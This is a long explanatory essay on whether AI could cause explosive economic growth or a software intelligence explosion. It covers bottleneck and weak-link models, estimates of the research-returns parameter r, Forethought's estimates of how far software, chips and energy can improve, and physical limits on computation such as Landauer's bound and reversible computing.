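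Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* traces the dispute to differing views of what holds technology back. If it's mainly human thinking, machines that think better than people could make growth explode. Vinding believes thinking is one bottleneck among many, along with mines, factories, power stations and scientific instruments. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that Intel's engineers have long used computers to design faster chips, which then help them design the next ones. This loop has kept improving computers, but Intel's growth has slowed.

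### Slower growth since the 1960s

World output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% a year in the 2010s. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and Vinding says every earlier run of three doublings ended with faster growth than it began with.

In an earlier essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Vinding tried a model in which growth rates are symmetrical around a peak in 1965. In the model, growth falls to 1.8% by 2037, 1% by 2082 and 0.13% by 2992. The fit so far is mediocre, since the model implies 2.5% growth in 2012 and one estimate of the actual rate is 3.5%. Vinding concluded only that nobody should be more than about 90% sure that growth will ever exceed its past peak.

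One of Vinding's readers replied that much of the slowdown comes from slower population growth. If so, machines that can do people's work would remove that cause. Output per person has also grown more slowly in rich countries, but the longer record is steadier. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years.

Vinding also suggests that growth may be slowing now because physical limits are only a few hundred or a few thousand years away. But a logistic curve barely slows that early. When a quantity is at a millionth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only a millionth lower than it would be without the ceiling. If growth is fading today, the cause is probably something much more immediate than a shortage of atoms.

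### Motors and solar panels

Efficiency has a hard physical limit that no AI could get around. Vinding and Murphy both give the example of electric motors. These are already about 90% efficient, so a perfect one would do only 11% more work with the same electricity. The best solar panels capture over 40% of the energy in sunlight, which leaves room for less than a 2.5-fold improvement.

Other technologies have much more room to improve. The same reader called Vinding's examples cherry-picked and offered counterexamples. When it's 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but current ones deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food, and crushing rock is about 1% efficient. Vinding answered that he had meant to list some important technologies near their limits,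 not to imply that all technologies are.

A bigger problem with the argument is that a motor's efficiency has little to do with how many motors people can build. Vinding accepts that growth could continue through sheer scaling but doubts that better software would cause it. Explosive economic growth would probably require energy production to grow explosively too, but growth in energy production has also been slowing.

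Binder's estimate of a doubling every year assumes no new technology. Binder thinks the main constraint on scaling is labour. More factories aren't much use today without more people to staff them. If AI and robots could do the work, factories could multiply even if their motors became no more efficient.

### Silicon and the predicted stall in AI

Vinding's other physical example is the silicon transistor. Engineers can't make one smaller than an atom, and even before they reach that limit, electrons start leaking through very thin barriers. Many forecasters expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end around 2025. The fastest supercomputer was already about ten times slower than it would have been if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued.

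Vinding expected software progress to slow along with hardware progress. He acknowledged that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown very quickly from 2012 to 2018, but thought this growth had since stopped. He also doubted that companies could afford to keep increasing it, given that the AI company DeepMind lost $572 million in 2018.

The computation used to train AI was still growing in 2023. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from that year between Clancy and Besiroglu on whether AI will cause explosive growth, Besiroglu reports that training computation had doubled every six months over the previous decade, which is about a thousandfold increase every five years. A company can buy more chips even if each new chip is only slightly better than the last, so in the short run this growth depends more on money than on the limit that the size of atoms sets on chips.

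A forum post titled *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicted that AI would level off at around the ability of a very intelligent person who had memorised all human knowledge. Its author expected chips and algorithms to run out of room for improvement. AI companies had also used much of the best training text, and getting new knowledge would require slow real-world experiments.

AI progress has continued through 2025 and 2026. According to Binder, by August 2026 AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The US government had also temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

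The post says AI advanced so quickly at chess and Go because computers can simulate these games, which lets a system learn from millions of attempts without new human data. This may help explain what the post got wrong, because mathematics and programming have a similar advantage. A computer can check a proof or run a program. The argument about experiments is stronger for medicine, because people still have to test each drug on patients.

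This record is evidence against a stall in AI, but it doesn't show whether economic growth will explode. Binder expects an industrial explosion once AI can do everything people do, but he still finds today's agents clumsy and hasn't managed to automate his own job.

### More researchers for the same growth

Growth also depends on new ideas, which have become more expensive to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, break growth into two parts:

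economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and his coauthors found that, at the time of their study, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so the economy's productivity growth had fallen by a factor of about 1.8 (41/23). They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine, and in more than 85% of the firms they studied.

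This limit is economic, since no law of physics sets the number of researchers that a new idea requires. These trends suggest that growth would gradually fade if the number of researchers stopped growing. That is a good argument for stagnation as long as only people do research.

AI could increase the number of researchers very quickly. A 23-fold increase in research effort took the US most of a century, but if the number of AI researchers doubled every year, the same increase would take four and a half years. Falling research productivity would then slow the acceleration and might prevent it.

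The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) discusses a calculation by Besiroglu and Ege Erdil which suggests that growth could be close to the threshold for accelerating. Suppose machines do all the work, including research, and people double the number of machines. With technology fixed, output might rise by a factor of 2^0.68, or about 1.6. Using an estimate from Bloom and his coauthors, the extra research would raise productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Together these exactly double output. If either factor were higher, output would more than double and growth would accelerate.

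The Foundation's essay disputes the second number. It predicts that each additional AI researcher will contribute less than the one before, so that the 0.32 falls towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. This could happen, since the estimate comes from a world with far fewer researchers. But it would be less of an obstacle to Binder's industrial explosion, which doesn't depend on new ideas.

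### Output held back by its slowest part

If nothing can speed up half of the work, making the other half infinitely productive only doubles output. Suppose a chair takes one hour to design and one hour to build, and the same person does both. If a computer starts producing the designs instantly, each chair takes the person one hour instead of two, so they make twice as many.

In the 2023 debate, Clancy considers what would happen if machines took over half of the tasks involved in developing new technology. If the people who used to do those tasks stayed unemployed, progress wouldn't speed up at all. If they learned the skills needed for the remaining tasks and shared that work, progress would be twice as fast.

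Clancy uses the same idea to explain how growth stayed steady through a century of automation. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year, each remaining task gets about 1% more workers. If each task in innovation also takes 1% more work each year, the two effects cancel out.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". Their model has a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If it is between 0 and 1, other tasks can partly make up for a shortage, but every task is still essential. When tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of:

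(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When s and σ are both one half, the factor is 2^1, again a doubling. The table gives the factor for other values. Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3.

| Share of spending that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
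| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output, and infinitely productive cognitive work would add only 19%. These gains are surprisingly small, but the estimates assume that the people who used to do the automated work stay idle.

Binder replies that these people can do the remaining tasks. If humans still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. To apply this to the formula, suppose workers start out spread evenly over equally productive tasks, then all move to the 5% that machines can't do. Each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers, so output rises by a factor of 3.6 × 20 = 72, or by a factor of 20 if σ is 0.

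This calculation is optimistic, because the extra workers would also need tools and space, and not every accountant could become good at the tasks that might resist automation. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

Whether a 20-fold increase counts as an explosion depends on how long it takes. Over 20 years, it would mean growth of 16% a year, but over a century only 3%. The argument therefore depends on how fast automation happens and whether some tasks will always need people.

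In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines improve at the pace they have in US business since 1950. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth fades only if such tasks exist, eventually falling to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the other simulations with fast improvement, weak links delay the explosion but don't prevent it.

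The historical estimates behind these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over at different dates. They calculate that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

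Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a different criticism, that little in the model is specific to AI. The model spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks, and it has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation sooner than Jones does, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

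Clancy responds to the point about directing research by arguing that companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive bottlenecks, yet growth hasn't accelerated. Besiroglu replies that past machines each automated a narrow set of tasks and often required costly changes to everything around them. A system that could do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once. This seems like a real difference, though it depends on AI becoming that general.

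### Laws, institutions and demand

Some bottlenecks are social. In Epoch AI's *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Luis Garicano points out that AI could design any number of promising drugs, but regulators would still have to approve them, and doctors would then have to learn to use them.

Binder expects regulation and slow adoption to delay an industrial explosion, but thinks it would be very hard to prevent one everywhere, because if one country banned robots, another could get rich and powerful by allowing them. That argument works better for factories than for medicine, since more machines in a neighbouring country wouldn't easily let a country avoid safety trials.

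The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that demand could keep up. A pizzeria might become more productive as it grows, but eventually people get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help with making hamburgers. Even very rich people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If the owners of machines kept spending all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

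That could well happen in an economy that produces only for consumers. But governments might want more factories and weapons because their rivals have them, and Binder expects such competition to keep reinvestment high.

Despite its doubts, the Foundation's essay predicts that growth will first speed up, possibly dramatically, through many S-curves as AI spreads through the economy, and then slow down. Part of the reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Adding 2 to 100 is 2% growth, but adding 2 to 200 is only 1%. A technology like electricity or AI can increase the yearly amount, after which the percentage starts falling again.

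### What economists forecast

Vinding was right that most economists don't expect an explosion. In a survey described in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist predicted US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The median employee of an AI company also predicted 2.5%.

Binder complains that economists often avoid the question by assuming that AI will hardly improve. He cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade, which in effect assumed that AI would keep its 2023 abilities. The survey is less open to this objection because it also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects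 of AI*. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that even in this scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

These forecasts are reasonable evidence that GDP growth will stay modest as long as people still do many essential tasks. They are weaker evidence about a world in which machines can do everything, because the scenario didn't include that. They are also forecasts of GDP, which might not reflect a takeoff.

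Clancy and Besiroglu considered AI that could do most or all human work. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65%. Clancy, who had made the case for bottlenecks, still put it at 10% to 20%.

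## The view that growth will speed up until it meets the limits

In Karnofsky's account, growth explodes because the economy turns output directly into minds. This may happen first in AI research, with digital researchers improving the software they run on. Hardly anyone thinks such a loop could run forever, so most people who expect an explosion expect a steep S-curve.

### The feedback and the number r

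Most of this debate uses a model that economists first applied to whole economies. Ho and Whitfill explain how it works for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, so doubling it halves the computation needed to train an equally capable system. Cumulative research input is all the research done on the problem so far. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. For example, r is 1 if doubling cumulative research input makes software twice as efficient, and 2 if it makes software four times as efficient.

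Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and doubling software efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. If A is software efficiency and S is cumulative research, both starting at 1, then:

A = S^r

growth rate of A = r × (research per year) / S, which is proportional to r × A / S

For A to double, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). When r is 1.2, that factor is 1.78, so each doubling takes 78% more research than the one before. But twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the last and 1.19 times as long. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but doublings get faster only if the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling needs.

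When r is above 1, growth follows the hyperbolic curve, with k equal to 1 − 1/r. An r of 1.2 gives a k of only about 0.17, but that is enough for an explosion.

### Forty doublings

Suppose software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings, and the first doubling takes six months. That starting pace, a fourfold improvement per year, is within the range of current estimates.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
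|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 doublings (a thousandfold) | 3.1 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| First 20 doublings (a millionfold) | 4.1 years | 10 years | 82 years |
| All 40 doublings | 4.5 years | 20 years | 2,700 years |
| Last doubling alone | 2 days | 6 months | 430 years |

A fairly small difference in r can change the length of the climb from four and a half years to more than 2,300 years. Most of that gap comes from the later doublings. Over the first ten, the fast case is only about four times as fast as the slow one.

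The two-day doubling is hard to take literally because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, the model puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. It therefore predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. In practice, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The table also keeps r constant, which can't be right near a ceiling. Once software is as good as it can be, more research doesn't improve it, so r has to fall to zero. Suppose r falls evenly with each doubling, from 1.2 at the start to 0.8 after 40 doublings. Those 40 doublings then take about 14 years. Progress is fastest around the middle, when r falls to 1 and software doubles in a little over two months, and the last doubling takes about a year.

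If r falls to 0.4 instead, it drops below 1 after only ten doublings. The first 20 doublings take nine years and the first 30 take about 70, but the last ten take tens of thousands of years. The ceiling is still 12 orders of magnitude above the starting point, but progress effectively levels off far below it.

### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of the distance to those limits. The paper, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures the distance in effective compute and splits it into three parts.

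- **Software** could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude.
- **Chip technology** could improve by about six. Forethought gets this by comparing the operations that today's chips do per joule with a maximum derived from the Landauer limit, the least energy it takes to erase a bit. Improvements to current kinds of chip would cover only about two of the six.
- **Chip production** could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. AI could take up to 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy does now. Using all of the Sun's output would add about nine more, for a total of 14.

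The room for an explosion depends on which of these AI can speed up.

| What AI improves | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 40 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 60 |
| All three, with energy captured on Earth | 23 | 76 |
| All three, with all the Sun's output | 32 | 106 |

Even the figure in the last row is less than half of the 70 orders of magnitude in Karnofsky's calculation, which used the whole galaxy and counted economic value. Forethought deliberately leaves out human obstacles such as regulation, and accepts that progress could slow long before it reaches any of these limits.

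### Where the software figure comes from

No law of physics gives the number of operations needed to learn something, so Forethought uses the human brain as a benchmark. The brain does roughly 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Forethought guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with about 10^29 FLOP, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were equally useful in both, the brain would learn about 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) more efficiently.

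The brain probably isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains also had to evolve to fit inside a skull and run on food, and people have to share what they know through language. Davidson and Houlden separately estimate the possible gains over the brain at another four to ten orders of magnitude. This brings the total to between nine and fifteen orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint.

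Each step is uncertain. An operation in a computer may be worth much more or less than one in a brain. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 10^24 FLOP includes none of that work. The last step is the least certain. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson explains that he asked various people to guess how far software could improve beyond the brain. He calls the resulting limits "especially speculative" and agrees that the range should be much wider. The two hardware figures are also uncertain, but they start from measurable quantities such as energy and sunlight.

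The uncertainty matters much more for how capable AI could become than for how long the climb would take, at least if r stays above 1. With r at 1.2, a climb of nine orders of magnitude takes 4.4 years and one of 15 takes 4.6. With r at 0.8, the same climbs take about 480 years and 15,000 years.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the estimates were uncertain enough that r could easily be below 1.

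Counting papers misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models, for example, rely on a technique called residual connections that owes a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different method for language models, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software across the field became about three times as efficient each year. They give computation two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. In natural logarithms, this works out as:

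r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly at the threshold, and it's very sensitive to the rate of software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Tenfold progress would raise r to about 2.0.

However, OpenAI's computing power was growing very quickly during those years, and a software-only explosion would have to happen without such growth. If computation provides two-thirds of research input, doubling the number of researchers alone increases research by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Ho and Whitfill conclude that the relevant r is then about a third as large, which puts all of their estimates below 1. The 0.96 becomes 0.32, and even the 2.0 becomes 0.67. For the corrected r to reach 1, software would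 already have to be improving about 30-fold a year, which is near the top of the range of two to 50.

AI research can still speed up enormously with r below 1, because companies keep buying chips. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI already did as much research as people, one more year at this rate would make their combined effort about 13 times as large. Forethought expects this growth to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

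This version of the argument depends on chips and electricity as well as ideas. Forethought expects the largest training runs to grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they reach limits such as the power supply. It projects that effective training compute will grow about fivefold a year over the decade, down from more than tenfold.

### Research that needs computers

Dividing r by three accounts only mildly for scarce computing power, since it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. The harsher objection applies the weak-link formula to AI research. Suppose labour and computation matter equally, and σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.7, as one study found for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Unlimited AI researchers could then make software progress at most about six times faster. Existing estimates for other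 parts of the economy imply maximum speed-ups of between two and 100 times.

Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists estimated σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in how clever or fast they are. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be about six times faster if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher. That change alone would produce the maximum speed-up that a σ of 0.7 allows.

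He also argues that the input researchers need is experiments, and that they can run more of them even when computation is held fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Over the previous decade, the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs that the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Software progress didn't slow down as a result, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count.

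This is a good reply to the manufacturing estimate, but it leaves σ for AI research very uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model suggests that labour can easily replace computation, but the other, which allows for the growing size of the best models, suggests that it can't.

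A different problem, raised in the Epoch AI newsletter, is that some software improvements work better with more computation. The newsletter describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of the measured progress between the two designs came from two improvements of this kind. Much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from using a few old ones on bigger computers.

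If so, existing estimates of r attribute too much of the progress to researchers, and some of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude might not be available on today's hardware, only after chip production has grown. The evidence for this is limited, though. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolation. Better training data also explains part of the progress, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation.

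The two sides disagree more about the arguments than about the odds. Davidson thinks σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that case, limited computing power would hardly slow an explosion until AI labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year. The Epoch AI author leans towards thinking an explosion won't happen, but gives a similar outcome a chance of about 15%.

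### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders, including the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't given enough support for the growth they assume.

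*Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about the paper, gives two of the reasons for doubt. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement, and a single bottleneck could stop an explosion.

The 40 doublings show that compounding works in both directions. A slight decline in research productivity prevents an explosion if researchers multiply more slowly than problems get harder, but makes little difference if they multiply faster. Falling productivity therefore can't settle the question without an estimate of r. The bottleneck argument is stronger, because correcting for fixed computing power pushes Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

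Thorstad's main complaint, that the growth assumptions lack support, still seems fair. Nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is above or below 1, which is a reason not to be confident of an explosion. But an r of 1.2 fits the evidence too well for anyone to dismiss the possibility.

The intelligence that Thorstad writes about also differs from the software efficiency in the model. Ho and Whitfill note that most models include additional AI researchers rather than cleverer ones, and that a huge number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. Greater intelligence might help research far more than greater numbers would, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

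### How much AI is speeding up AI research

By 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the work at AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source programmers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models speed developers up materially, although METR no longer trusts the design of the trial it used to measure this.

Later figures are higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. That doesn't mean research sped up by the same factor, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the productivity of individual Anthropic researchers by July 2026. A simple model that Kwa published in February predicts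 that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it's getting harder to test how good publicly available models are at work relevant to AI R&D.

The most striking evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The company's chief scientist published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

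This acceleration may have a more ordinary explanation than the feedback loop starting. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of mostly human research and a backlog of unused computing power could have paid off at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the start of the acceleration as the result of two years of research. If this explanation is right, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

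Pretraining loss also doesn't capture some kinds of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in 2024, before AI was much help to experienced programmers, so AI probably contributed little to the research behind that acceleration. It may contribute more to the next one. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

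Even a clear speed-up from AI wouldn't show that r is above 1. In the model, if the amount of research done each year suddenly quadruples, software progress becomes four times as fast whatever r is. The extra speed then fades as problems get harder if r is 0.8, but keeps growing if r is 1.2. A few years of fast progress could therefore be consistent with either value, especially while companies are also adding chips.

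Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this more directly, by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much their software improves. Small experiments are feasible, but checking whether the results hold for the largest models would take a full-scale training run, which very few organisations can afford.

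## How much computing physics allows

Forethought got its six orders of magnitude for better chips from the Landauer limit. Physicists have derived several other limits on computers. Together, the limits cover the heat a computer gives off, the operations it does per second, and the bits it stores. A computer can be close to one of these limits and far from the others.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applies most of these limits to an imaginary computer that has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, and works as well as the laws of physics permit. Nobody knows how to build it, but applying the limits to the same machine lets us compare them.

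### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least E = kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, E is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits at that temperature.

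The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the difference between those two cases has to be preserved somewhere else. If it isn't in another part of the computer's memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Many ordinary logic operations lose information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

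Landauer's limit doesn't apply to operations that a computer can undo, such as swapping 0 and 1. In the 1950s, John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must use at least kT ln 2 of energy. The limit also doesn't restrict how fast a computer can run, and anyone with twice as much energy can erase twice as many bits.

### From bits to AI chips

To compare the limit with AI chips, Forethought estimates how many bits a chip erases per FLOP. If the chip works with 8-bit numbers, each operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses about eight bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds up to ten:

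3 × 10^20 erasures per joule / 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

Its figure for early 2025 chips is about 10^13 FLOP per joule. The ceiling is three million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) higher.

The 2025 figure looks about right for 2026 too. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. They expect the minimum energy per operation to rise with the square of the number of bits, so that is equivalent to about 5.7 × 10^12 operations per joule with 8-bit numbers. They also cite a finding that the efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip most AI runs on, had doubled every 2.7 years. If that trend continued after 2022, the best chips of 2026 would do about 1.6 × 10^13 8-bit operations per joule.

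A factor of three million is 21.5 doublings. At 2.7 years each, they would take 58 years, so the trend could last until the early 2080s. If AI helped engineers double efficiency every year, they'd reach the ceiling in about 22 years. Starting from 1.6 × 10^13 instead of 10^13 would shorten the 58 years by less than two.

Ten erasures per operation is a rough guess. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erased one bit, the ceiling would be about 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per joule.

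A chip that stored its bits with only kT ln 2 of energy would also be useless, because random heat would keep flipping them. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(-E/kT), which is one half when E is kT ln 2. The chance falls to about one in a thousand if the barrier is ten times as high, and to about one in 10^30 if it is 100 times as high. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times kT ln 2. A chip that lost all of this energy each time it erased a bit would be limited to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

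### How much better present chips can get

Engineers would have to replace present technology long before then. Almost all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from silicon transistors. In a CMOS chip, most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires that connect them. Ho and colleagues estimate the wires' share like this:

energy per operation = number of wires × length × capacitance per unit length × voltage²

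The energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends on the wire's capacitance, which is how much charge it takes up at a given voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, and reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes more than 30 times as much.

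Ho and colleagues put ranges on all these quantities and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for the maximum efficiency with 4-bit numbers. This is about 200 times better than the H100 after adjusting for the size of the numbers, which leaves room for 7.7 doublings. At the recent pace, those would take 21 years, and efficiency would stop improving around 2043. The estimate is uncertain by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which moves the date by about six years either way.

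To reach Forethought's ceiling from there, efficiency would have to improve by another factor of about 25,000. Ho and colleagues' estimate doesn't apply to chips that signal with light, calculate inside the memory, or avoid erasing bits. Any of these might continue the trend past its estimated end in the 2040s, though all would need new kinds of hardware.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, and computers can avoid nearly all erasure. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a machine can do any computation in steps it can undo. The machine keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, which clears the record without erasing anything. Engineers call this reversible computing.

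AI could in principle gain a lot from reversible computing. Most of the work of training and running AI is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10^12 operations by the usual method. A chip that erases ten bits per operation would erase 2 × 10^13 bits. A reversible machine could undo all the intermediate steps, and even if it then erased both original matrices, it would erase only 1.6 × 10^9 bits, or less than a thousandth of a bit per operation.

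Reversible computing has several drawbacks. Running the computation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and recording intermediate results takes up memory. The machine also has to work slowly to save energy. Present chips waste energy because they charge and discharge their circuits abruptly. A reversible chip moves the charge gradually and recovers most of the energy. In the standard circuit model, taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth, but doing the same amount of work per second then requires ten times as many circuits.

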